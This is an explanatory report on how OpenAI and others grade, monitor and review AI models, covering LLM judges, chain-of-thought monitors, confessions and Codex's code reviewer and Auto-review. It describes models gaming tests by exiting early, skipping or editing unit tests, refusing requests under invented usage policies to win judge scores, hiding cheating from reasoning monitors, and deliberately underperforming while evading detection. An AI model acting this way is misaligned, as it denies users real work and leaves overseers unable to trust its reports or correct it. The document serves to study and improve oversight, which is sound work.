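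OpenAI did not explain how it scored proofs during training. Three former Olympiad medallists graded each final proof and agreed unanimously on its correctness, which is evidence for the result but does not show what signal the model was trained on.

Commentators connected the Olympiad technique with the universal verifier. Some concluded that the technique was simply a language model acting as judge, with more computing power and information than the model it judged. Others thought the universal verifier grew out of the prover–verifier paper. OpenAI appears to have published no technical description of a universal verifier, so the language-model judge explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card says that the company's reasoning models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but this was also true of o1.

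The case that the reported system descends from the 2024 verifier is weaker. In both, a model called a verifier scores another model's work. But the 2024 verifier was deliberately small, was trained on problems with known answers, and existed to make solutions easier to check, whereas the reported system would be strong and well-informed, and most useful on problems without known answers.

The Olympiad proofs also don't read like the product of legibility training. Wei called their style "a little atrocious" and said the team had not worked as hard on readability, though OpenAI knew how to improve it. Brown said ChatGPT could rewrite the proofs more readably without making them wrong, and that the team published the originals for transparency. The prover–verifier work may have influenced a later grader inside OpenAI, but no public evidence shows that it did.

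### Shared blind spots and gaming

Developers usually train a grader on much the same text as the model it grades, and often by similar methods, so the two are likely to make some of the same mistakes. *On Deliberative Alignment*, a forum essay, objected that deliberative alignment uses the model "as the judge of its own outputs" after inviting it to help shape its own training criteria. The author accepted the technique for limited purposes but would be alarmed if it became the main alignment strategy, since it might teach a model little more than to avoid technical breaches of written rules. OpenAI's account describes the judge as separate from the model being trained, but the two could still make the same mistakes.

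Adding more graders helps only if their errors are independent. If three graders each miss a certain flaw 20% of the time and their misses are unrelated, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases. If they miss it for the same reason, the figure stays at 20%.

Graders may also lack the skill to recognise good work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on tasks its staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judges them by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models averaged 65% on these tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and found that none met its standard for employees.

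Epoch measured how well models do the work, not how well they judge it, and judging is often easier. But a model that makes certain mistakes in its own reports may well overlook them in another model's. Its verdicts would then be consistent but wrong, like those of the seven raters who chose the tidy program that crashes.

The other danger is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high training score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested how easily this happens. Their tasks had no right answers, so they used scores from 0 to 9 given by gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, as the standard of truth. They trained smaller judges to imitate those scores and then used the judges to train other models. Finally, they had gpt-oss-120b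 score the trained models' answers to 1,000 held-out requests.

Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The largest immediate judge and a reasoning judge less than a third of its size agreed with the large model almost equally well, scoring 87.8 and 85.9 on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement. The immediate judge was worse for training despite its slightly higher score. Models trained against immediate judges earned higher and higher scores from their own judge, while their scores from the large model started to fall. Models trained against reasoning judges also received very high scores from the large model.

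The success of the reasoning judges was partly not real. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the models had learned to refuse requests by claiming that they violated a usage policy, make up a policy to fit, and add their own assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The large judge accepted these answers, even though the researchers had already added a rule to its instructions against trying to get a high score this way.

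The trick also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in the training. One of the trained models, a version of Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters, was much weaker than either judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers, it won 89.6% of comparisons against the baseline, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

### Graders with more compute, tools or answers

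One response is to spend more computing power on grading. In the same experiments, reasoning judges that thought for longer produced better models. Models trained against judges that scored without reasoning still did badly, even when the large model wrote evaluation criteria for those judges. Reasoning judges needed to learn from the large model's written reasoning as well as its scores. This approach takes a lot of computing power, because the judge has to read and think about every answer the model produces in training. Liu and colleagues gave the judges four groups of eight processors, as many as they used for the training itself. More computing power also does not solve the most worrying problem, since it was the models trained against the best judges that learned to deceive stronger judges.

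Tools address the problem more directly. A grader that only reads the program for averaging a list may be misled by its tidy comments, as the seven raters were, but one that runs the program on an empty list will see it crash, even if it shares the author's blind spots. Access to sources helps in the same way with factual claims. The grader then depends less on its own beliefs, but it still has to find the right page or choose the right test, and it will miss the bug if it never tries an empty list.

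Reference material also simplifies grading. Comparing an answer with a correct one is usually easier than judging it alone, and a judge that has the real policy, as in deliberative alignment, can catch a model that invents one. The judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment had general rules about helpfulness and harmlessness but no such text. However, tools and reference answers help most on tasks that are already fairly easy to verify. A good essay or a sound research plan may have no test to run and no single correct answer, and developers would most like a universal verifier for tasks like these.

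People can also check the grader on a sample. Mu and colleagues did this with their 518 labelled answers and then with a blind evaluation of the finished models. This works for refusals because a person can recognise a rude apology or bomb-making instructions. But Noam Brown, who helped build the Olympiad model, said its proofs were already too hard for him to grade.

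## Reading the model's reasoning without training it (2024–2026)

Reasoning models write a chain of thought and an answer. OpenAI trains the answers with AI graders, but since o1-preview, the first o-series model, it has tried not to grade the chain of thought. Instead, it has another model read the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki explained the reason for not training a model's reasoning directly. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever reasoning led to a high reward. If the reward depends only on the result, a model that plans to cheat gains nothing by leaving the plan out of its chain of thought. If bad plans were penalized, cheating without writing the plan down would earn a higher reward than cheating openly.

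OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning from users. A model may go over the details of a dangerous chemical before refusing a request, so a company that published the reasoning would have to train the reasoning to follow content rules. Pachocki said OpenAI hid it mainly to protect it from such training, and secondarily to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's output. Outsiders cannot confirm the order of these motives, since the commercial one alone would have led to the same design. He wrote that OpenAI had "strived to maintain" the rule against such training since then, which leaves open whether the company ever broke it.

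### Checkable answers and private reasoning

Prover–verifier training, by contrast, rewards a model's written steps for being easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues' prover wrote its working and its answer as one text, so they could not reward one without the other. A reasoning model separates the two, so a developer could train the final answer to be legible to readers and leave the chain of thought untrained for monitoring.

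Baker, Huizinga and colleagues warned in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025) that training a model's answers may also change its reasoning, because the same network writes both. Leaving the reasoning untrained also gives up the legibility that prover–verifier training was meant to secure. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions eventually became unintelligible. OpenAI rewards its reasoning models in a similar way, and little except the habits they learned from human text keeps their reasoning readable.

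A monitor needs reasoning that is both faithful and legible. Baker and colleagues call reasoning faithful with respect to a behaviour if it contains the information needed to predict that behaviour, and legible if the monitor can understand it. Complete reasoning in French, for example, is faithful but illegible to a monitor that reads only English. Prover–verifier training improves legibility, but a clear solution can still leave out how the model reached its answer. Even so, Baker and colleagues suggested that training objectives like those of the prover–verifier game might one day make reasoning easier to monitor, or help to detect when it has become misleading.

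### A weaker model as the monitor

Two of these researchers, Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, had also worked on the 2023 weak-to-strong paper. The new work again paired a weak model with a strong one, but the weak model only monitored the strong one. While OpenAI was training a reasoning model stronger than o3-mini, GPT-4o read its work in real time. The stronger model had to add features to small code repositories until it passed all the unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code works. GPT-4o had no special training for monitoring, only instructions to look for ways the stronger model got around the tests without doing the real work.

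The reasoning model found two tricks that worked on almost every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made tests skip themselves. Each trick spread quickly through the training run until the researchers fixed the bug that allowed it. Both left a recognisable line in the code, so the researchers could find the cases afterwards with a text search and count how many the GPT-4o monitors had caught. They compared a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs with one that also saw its reasoning.

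| | Actions and outputs only | Reasoning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, early exit | 40% | 93% |
| Recall, skipped tests | 80% | 97% |
| Recall, both tricks | 60% | 95% |
| Precision, both tricks | 81% | 77% |

With the reasoning, GPT-4o missed 5% of cases instead of 40%. The precision figures are probably too low for both monitors, because the text search recognised only these two tricks and counted correct reports of any other cheating as false alarms.

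The reasoning was often blunt. In one case the model wrote that a real solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" a checking function so that it always returned true. GPT-4o could spot a problem without understanding the code as well as the model that wrote it. This was easier than CriticGPT's job of finding bugs in the code itself, and it explains how a much weaker programmer could be a useful overseer. The even weaker GPT-4o-mini also caught some of the cheating, though far less.

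The two tricks were also easy for people to notice. The researchers spotted the early exit at about the same time as the monitor, and thought they would soon have found the other trick. A monitor is more useful for catching rarer tricks that work on only one task, and GPT-4o flagged several of these, such as empty functions where the tests were weak. The researchers had come across few that it missed, but they had not looked systematically, so the total is unknown.

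### Penalising the reasoning

A developer who can detect cheating in a model's reasoning may be tempted to train the model not to trigger the detector. Baker and colleagues tried this on a less capable model. To measure cheating without a monitor, they let the model edit the unit tests, though its instructions forbade this. A solution counted as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. The monitor, GPT-4o, saw only the model's reasoning.

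Without a penalty, the model cheated increasingly during training, and by the halfway point the monitor caught almost all of the cheating. With the penalty, the model earned a reward only if it passed the tests and did not trigger the monitor. It cheated less than the model trained without the penalty and solved more tasks properly. But it still cheated at a significant rate, its reasoning now read like an ordinary attempt to fix the code, and the monitor's recall fell to near zero.

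Suppose 100 attempts pass the tests: 50 are honest, 40 cheat and admit it in the reasoning, and 10 cheat without mentioning it. The monitor catches the 40 that admit it, a recall of 80%, and the penalty removes their reward. Training then makes both honest attempts and silent cheating more common, and silent cheating may be easier to learn on hard tasks. The monitor finds no cheating in any of the attempts that earn a reward, even though some of them cheat.

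This result is partly due to the experiment's design, since a monitor that saw the model's actions could have noticed the edited tests. The researchers hid the actions from the monitor to study pressure on the reasoning in isolation. They also thought more complicated cheating might be hard to do without reasoning about it openly, though they expected this difficulty to shrink as models improved.

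Light pressure helped at first. The researchers also used the monitor as a filter, drawing up to 32 attempts at a task until one passed. Early in training, the penalised model produced more honest solutions than the ordinary model and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, its rate of undetected cheating rose quickly, while that of the filtered ordinary model stayed low. By halfway through training, however, the ordinary model often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts. A developer could stop the penalty at the right moment only by knowing the true rate of cheating, which is seldom available for real tasks.

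OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) advised developers against applying strong training pressure to the reasoning of frontier models and urged extreme caution with light pressure. Developers who wanted to show users the reasoning could have a separate model summarise it. Baker and colleagues wrote that developers might have to accept a "monitorability tax", such as a slightly weaker or more expensive model, to keep the reasoning useful. The advice complicated an older view in safety research, which favoured rewarding good reasoning steps over good results because this was supposed to produce right answers for the right reasons.

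Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other organisations reached similar conclusions in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which called monitoring promising but imperfect and recommended more research on it.

### Accidental and indirect pressure

Developers can break the rule by accident, and Anthropic has done so more than once. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error also affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time.

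Other pressures are harder to avoid because they come from ordinary parts of development. Baker and colleagues listed several:

- OpenAI fixed bugs in its training tasks that the monitor had helped it to find. Any cheating that the monitor missed could continue to earn rewards.
- Users may prefer answers with a pleasant summary of the reasoning. Training on their preferences would then affect the reasoning indirectly.
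- A penalty for long reasoning, to save money, could push a model to do more of its thinking without writing it down.
- Before reinforcement learning, developers may train a model to imitate examples of reasoning, as OpenAI does in deliberative alignment. The examples could introduce less informative reasoning, which later training would reinforce.

Calling the reasoning "unsupervised" is a slight exaggeration. OpenAI avoids scoring it during reinforcement learning, but deliberative alignment trains the model on examples of reasoning.

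### The monitorability evaluations

Baker and colleagues could measure the monitor on only two known tricks and one kind of deliberate cheating. In December 2025 OpenAI published a broader set of 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, describe three types:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the answer.
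- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that only certain theorems can solve. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome tests ask the monitor to predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether a program cheats.

The score combines two error rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of cheating that the monitor catches, and the true negative rate is the share of honest work that it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and leaves 80% of the honest work unflagged scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores 0, because its true negative rate is 0.

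According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better in almost every setting than those that read only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Monitorability was very low, however, on a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users too readily. Monitors improved when they reasoned for longer, and they improved faster if they could see the monitored model's chain of thought.

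The researchers looked for signs that further training would erode these results. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. They also pretrained a series of models using amounts of computing power that spanned a hundredfold range, then gave each the same reinforcement learning on maths, science and coding. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Using the small model takes more computing power per answer and perhaps sacrifices a little ability, which is one form of the monitorability tax. But the researchers trained each size only once, and one model in the series was far from the trend.

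The researchers also found a way to get more information with little extra computation. After a model had answered, they asked it a follow-up question, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. Monitors did better when they could read the model's reasoning about the follow-up question, especially if its original reasoning had been short. The new answers alone helped less, so the reasoning revealed more than the answers did.

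In April 2026 OpenAI released data and code for many of the tests. It also added results for older models to those models' system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. Other developers can now run these tests on their own models, but outsiders cannot directly check OpenAI's scores because the company still hides the raw reasoning.

### Confessions

In the same month as the evaluations, OpenAI introduced a method that trains a model to report its own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes it as an early proof of concept. After its main answer, the model writes a second output, called a confession, that states whether it broke its instructions or took shortcuts. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Manas Joglekar, another of the weak-to-strong researchers, and his colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to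 do this.

OpenAI rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps whatever reward its main answer earned. For example, if the model earns 1 point for a program that passes its tests by cheating and another for an honest confession, admitting the cheating brings its total to 2. Denying it leaves the total at 1, provided that the judge recognises the denial as false. If the model lost the first point by admitting the cheating, both choices would earn 1, and training would not favour honesty. In a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Joglekar, Boaz Barak, Gabriel Wu and Jeremy Chen compared the confession to an "anonymous tip line" on which a wrongdoer can turn itself in and keep the proceeds.

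The method fits the policy on reasoning because it trains the model on a new text, the confession, and not on the chain of thought. It also resembles the 2022 experiments in which a model criticised its own summaries, although a confession covers what the model did as well as the quality of its answer.

OpenAI tested the model in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it confessed. If it misbehaved in half of the cases, it confessed to about 91% of its failures, but if it misbehaved in a tenth, it confessed to only 56%.

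The method's weak point is the judge's ability to check confessions. If a model confesses to a specific fault, the judge can look for it, just as a rater can confirm a bug that CriticGPT has reported. But a confession that nothing went wrong is as hard to check as the answer itself, and if the judge regularly accepts false ones, training will reward them. The method should therefore work worst on tasks where the judge can't easily find faults, which are also the tasks where OpenAI most wants an honest report.

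### Why monitoring became less reliable

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking how its alignment training generalizes, and wrote that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes. Agents now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And better initial training lets them do more without writing any reasoning.

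The first cause is a new form of the conflict between checkable output and private reasoning. When a model thinks and then writes an answer, a developer can separate the two. An agent that works alongside people for hours doesn't allow that clear separation, so training its messages may also train some of its reasoning.

OpenAI has measured the other two. For the second it uses CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that pair an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters. A low score is better, because a model that cannot control the form of its reasoning probably cannot disguise the content either. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) reports that the model followed the instruction in only 0.3% of chains of thought 10,000 characters long.

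Six months later the results had changed sharply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, the company's most capable public model at the time, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (OpenAI, 750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
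| Followed instructions about its reasoning (UK institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved half of the time without written reasoning (UK institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The two institutions used different control tests, so their percentages are not comparable, but both found a large increase. The maths figures, which are relevant to the third cause, may be too high for Astra because the institute could not rule out that some of the problems were in Astra's training data.

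Astra was also harder to monitor when nobody had asked it to hide anything. A monitor that read only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at length, though not in every test. A monitor with access to everything, including actions, also did worse on Astra. A monitor with access to only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. OpenAI attributed some of that gain to flaws in the tests.

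OpenAI then ran tests in which it told the models to misbehave and avoid detection. When the researchers had Astra deliberately fail questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the failures, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra secretly underperforming in tests. Monitors that also saw the models' actions were much better at detecting sabotage. A specialised monitor that saw the full record caught almost all of it, although OpenAI's production system sometimes gave serious cases too low a priority.

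In another test, Astra had to solve a hidden maths problem that it could not do without written reasoning. A monitor that saw the full record always noticed it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) takes this as a sign that the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If the UK institute's estimate is right, though, the length of such tasks grew more than eightfold between two models.

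OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol, drawing about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Fewer flags could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that its misbehaviour was less visible. The higher scores for monitors that read only actions are some evidence that it misbehaved less, but they do not rule out failures that leave no trace in the actions, such as deliberately poor work.

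The UK institute could generally follow Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. This is a mild version of what Kirchner and colleagues saw when they rewarded only correct answers. The institute had not finished testing Astra as an agent and made no claim about its overall monitorability. OpenAI gives outside users summaries in place of the raw reasoning. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing, which would hamper anyone outside OpenAI who relied on them for monitoring.

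It is unclear how much of the decline OpenAI could have avoided. If the models' greater ability is the only cause, keeping the reasoning unsupervised will not stop it. If indirect pressures such as those on Baker and colleagues' list contributed, OpenAI could try to remove them. The two stable training runs in the 2025 evaluations suggest that reinforcement learning did not do much damage at that scale, but they are weak evidence about the larger runs since.

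Pachocki thought the problems could be overcome. He hoped to combine reasoning monitors with ones that read a model's internal activity, and mentioned confessions as a related idea that OpenAI was pursuing. He still expected doubts about monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress in general.

In Astra's system card, OpenAI warned that if later models became harder to monitor at a similar rate, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current monitors could detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI was studying whether later training runs could undo Astra's greater control over its own reasoning, and how to defend against misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. It acknowledged "real uncertainty" about whether this work would succeed.

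## AI reviewers in use: code, agent actions and internal monitoring (2025–2026)

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can miss faults that the reasoning never mentions, so OpenAI also checks the finished work. Its best-documented tool for this is a code reviewer built into Codex, its coding agent. Maja Trębacz, one of the CriticGPT researchers, led the December 2025 report on the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but was designed for simpler tasks, and they considered it unsuitable for deployment.

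The reviewer works on pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which other developers normally read and approve before it takes effect. Codex can review every pull request automatically and post comments on it, or a developer can ask for a review before sharing the change.

In a talk about the project, Trębacz said it was practical to start with code review because developers already do it and trust it, so nobody has to persuade them to adopt a new safety routine. She worried about what she called the "oh no zone", in which AI agents produce code faster than people can verify it. The obvious danger is a bug that causes a serious failure, but she found it more frightening that people might gradually stop understanding their own systems, which would make subtle failures harder to notice.

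### What CriticGPT lacked

CriticGPT read a question and one short program. The Codex reviewer reasons before it comments, can use tools, and can read all the files in a project's repository. Most earlier attempts at automatic review gave a model only the diff (the lines a change adds or removes) and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This is the fastest method, but it doesn't show how the change affects the rest of the project.

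Suppose a developer changes a function that reports how long a task has been running, so that it returns milliseconds instead of seconds. The changed lines are correct, but a program in another file, meant to stop any task after 60 seconds, still compares the result with 60 and will now stop every task almost immediately. A reviewer that sees only the diff can't see this bug. One that can search the repository will find the other file, and if it can also run the code, it can observe a task stopping too early.

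OpenAI tested GPT-5, its general-purpose model at the time, as a code reviewer. Given only the diff and a standard prompt, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. It caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it also had the repository and could run code. OpenAI then trained GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model for programming, specifically to review code. People who judged both models' comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects found GPT-5-Codex's less likely to be wrong or unimportant than GPT-5's.

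Those judgements are less reliable than they look. Trębacz said that OpenAI had hired very experienced engineers to make them, but even they found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when they had not written the code and would never have to maintain it. Several times she had dismissed a comment on her own code, then discovered after an hour of digging that Codex was right. The evaluators probably made the same mistake, and they may also have accepted some convincing but wrong comments.

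Her experience also weakens the general argument for critics, that checking a reported bug is easier than finding it. A rater could confirm the `/safedir` bug by trying one path, but a bug that depends on several files may take an hour to confirm.

Because the evaluation was so uncertain, OpenAI judged whether the reviewer helped by putting it into use, first with Trębacz's team, then with the rest of the company, and then with outside customers.

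### When a comment is worth posting

A reviewer that comments on everything will find more bugs, but developers stop reading it. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accepted slightly lower recall in exchange for higher precision. They wanted the reviewer to post the comments with the highest

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A correct comment prevents the damage that the bug would have done. Checking a comment takes the developer's time whether or not the comment is right. The following example measures everything in minutes and assumes that each false alarm causes a loss equal to 20 minutes, through needless edits and lost trust.

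| Comment | Chance it is correct | Saved if correct | Checking | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This change can delete customer records | 30% | 600 | 15 | 180 − 15 − 14 = +151 |
| This search will be slow on long lists | 60% | 40 | 10 | 24 − 10 − 8 = +6 |
| This note has a spelling mistake | 99% | 1 | 2 | 1 − 2 − 0.2 = about −1.2 |

The reviewer should post the warning about deleted records, even though it is probably wrong, and leave out the spelling comment, which is almost certainly right but too minor to be worth reading. With these numbers, it should report the deletion if it is more than about 6% sure, and the slow search if it is more than 50% sure. CriticGPT's length modifier also traded missed bugs against false alarms, but it added the same bonus for every highlighted passage, however serious the problem.

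The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows how much harm a false alarm does. A developer who has just read five false alarms may skip the sixth comment, which is correct, and the formula has to count that missed bug as harm done by the first five. Trębacz and colleagues described their own balance as an "opinionated guess". A medical device and a personal notebook need different settings, so developers can change the balance with written instructions for a whole project or one part of it. The instructions can ask for anything from only the most critical and certain bugs to as many findings as possible.

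### Checking code during training

OpenAI also checks code automatically while it trains models to write it, but it treats those checks and the shipped reviewer as separate tasks with opposite priorities. In training, a missed bug is the more serious error because the model earns a reward for writing it. With a false alarm, the model only loses the reward for one good program, and no one has to read the false report.

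A hypothetical checker flags 95% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones. If a model writes 50 faulty and 50 sound programs during training, the checker lets through 40 sound programs and two or three faulty ones, so about 94% of the programs that earn a reward are sound. If developers use the same checker and 10 of every 100 changes contain a serious bug, it flags nine or ten of those and 18 of the sound changes. About two in three warnings are then false, and developers soon turn the checker off.

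A training check can also use extra facts about the task to test precisely whether a program follows the instructions, while the reviewer has to infer what the developer wanted from an incomplete description and the project's conventions.

Trębacz and colleagues thought that using one verifier for both jobs could make it fail at both. A model that learned to satisfy an over-sensitive verifier might become overly cautious or adopt a stilted style. Because Codex uses the same model to write and review code, these habits could also make its reviews worse.

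The training of OpenAI's code reviewer is some of the best public evidence of how far the company has taken its critic research. OpenAI trained the reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so both released models were trained to find faults in code. Trębacz and colleagues also called the automatic checks used in training "reward models", which means that AI or automated judges are part of the production training of OpenAI's coding models. They did not say how much of that scoring comes from language models and how much from ordinary tests.

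Trębacz said that developers' reactions could also provide extra training signals for recursive reward modelling, the method OpenAI had planned in 2022 to use as the basis for its oversight. She presented this as an opportunity and did not say that OpenAI was already using the reactions in training.

### The promise to help human raters

In June 2024, OpenAI planned to give critics to its RLHF raters, not to developers. Trębacz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that CriticGPT was unsuitable for deployment, but they were discussing reviews of real projects for developers, who need fast and accurate comments on large repositories. A contractor who rates a short program for fifty minutes could tolerate a slower and noisier critic, so their remark does not settle whether OpenAI carried out its plan.

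OpenAI may have given its raters AI critics to help them, but its later accounts of AI reviewers do not confirm it. Trębacz and colleagues did not mention critics for raters in their 2025 report or their 2026 post on agent permissions, and neither did OpenAI in its July 2026 post on long-running models. These documents cover products and monitoring, so they would be unlikely to discuss data labelling, and the omission is only slight evidence that OpenAI dropped the plan. The 2025 work involved paid evaluators in only one place, where engineers rated the critic's comments rather than using them to rate other work.

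### What the usage figures mean

According to Trębacz and colleagues, by October 2025 the reviewer was handling every pull request inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. More than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. When it left a comment, the author changed the code 52.7% of the time, often with help from Codex.

OpenAI also reported that the reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by the cloud version of Codex, and that 46% of those comments led to a change in the code. On pull requests written by people, 53% of comments led to a change. Trębacz and colleagues concluded that the reviewer was similarly effective on both kinds of code.

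The seven-point gap has several possible causes. The reviewer's comments on model-written code may be slightly worse, or people may be less inclined to fix code they did not write. Edits are also an imperfect measure of whether comments are correct, because an author may make a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken reviewer or put off fixing a real bug. The share of positive reactions covers only comments that received a reaction.

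More importantly, none of these figures includes the bugs the reviewer missed. Suppose 100 pull requests contain a bug, the reviewer comments on 60 of them, and authors fix 30. If Codex then learned to write bugs that its own reviewer overlooks, the reviewer might comment on only 40, and authors might fix 20. The share of comments that lead to an edit would still be 50%, and the company could easily mistake the drop in comments for an improvement in the code.

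A count of bugs found after approval would be more informative. OpenAI reported seeing fewer approved changes that later needed a bug fix, but it gave no number. Its models and its developers' habits were changing at the same time, so the reviewer may account for only part of the decline.

### Is checking cheaper than writing?

The 2022 plan assumed that judging work is much easier than producing it. Trębacz and colleagues tested a version of this assumption that compares how much compute each takes. They argued that writing a correct change often takes a broad search and many tokens, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes only a specific suspicion and a check. In the millisecond example, a single search for other uses of the function is enough.

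OpenAI researchers collected bugs that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed, then had GPT-5.1-Codex review the same code with different token budgets. Even when the reviewer used a small fraction of the tokens it took to write the code, it found a large share of the serious bugs. Larger budgets mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate.

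The result supports the claim for a limited kind of checking. Finding one existing bug takes little work, but certifying that a program has no bugs means ruling out every possible one, which can take more work than writing the program did. The comparison also counts only the model's tokens. It leaves out the hour that Trębacz spent confirming a comment on her own code, and a developer's hour may cost more than the whole review.

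The choice of test bugs also makes the reviewer look better than it is. An earlier reviewer had found every bug in the set. A new reviewer of the same family is likely to find the same kinds of bug, and both may miss other kinds. CriticGPT's natural bugs had the opposite bias, since a person had caught each one first. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledged that their test could not show whether the extra findings from a longer review were correct, because someone would first have to check them.

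The most worrying result is that the reviewer consistently found a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex's own code than in human-written code. When the researchers cut the reviewer's budget, its recall also fell faster on Codex's code. They suggested that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to verify. Another possibility is that a model is worst at noticing the mistakes it tends to make. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but both matter for oversight because models are writing a growing share of code.

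Because the same model does both jobs, Codex should get better at reviewing code whenever it gets better at writing it. The risk is that the writer learns to avoid or exploit the checks. Trębacz and colleagues admitted that they had no clean, direct way to measure this, so they compared how often the reviewer raised useful points on Codex's code and on people's code. That comparison would reveal a reviewer whose comments had become useless, but it could miss one that had stopped catching certain bugs, as in the example of the 100 pull requests.

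### Over-reliance

A good reviewer can also make people less careful. Trębacz and colleagues warned that teams might treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety, and Trębacz said in her talk that people were already starting to rely on the reviewer for verification. She did not consider this reliance a large problem then. OpenAI tracks how many problems get past review as a rough measure of the effect.

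How much this matters depends on what human reviewers would have caught. Suppose a careful colleague finds 50 of 100 bugs, the AI reviewer finds 60, and the two miss bugs independently. Together they find 80. If the colleague instead approves changes unread whenever the AI has no comments, the team finds 60. That is still more than the colleague would find alone, so the team's record improves and nobody notices that a careful reading would have caught 20 of the 40 missed bugs.

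### Auto-review of an agent's actions

The code reviewer advises a person, who decides what to do. In April 2026 OpenAI released a reviewer for Codex that makes the decision itself. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands. To do anything else, such as reach the internet, it has to stop and ask the user. Before this release, the only alternative was Full Access, a mode that removes the restrictions.

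Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argued in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that constant requests for permission make people less safe. Some users tire of the requests and switch to Full Access. Others write rules that approve requests in bulk, and a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command that begins with `python`, which can run almost any program. Users who keep approving requests by hand may not understand them.

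Auto-review sends each request to cross the boundary to a separate Codex agent, which considers what the user wanted, the context, the security policy and the likely effect. This reviewer should block actions that could do serious or lasting harm, such as leaking or deleting data or weakening security settings, but it may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. It explains each refusal so the main agent can look for a safer way to continue. OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because the main agent is trying to finish a task and tends to treat a refusal as an obstacle.

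To illustrate how this works inside the company, OpenAI published a breakdown of 10,000 actions:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 of them and refused 7.
- After 4 of the refusals, Codex found a safer alternative. After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

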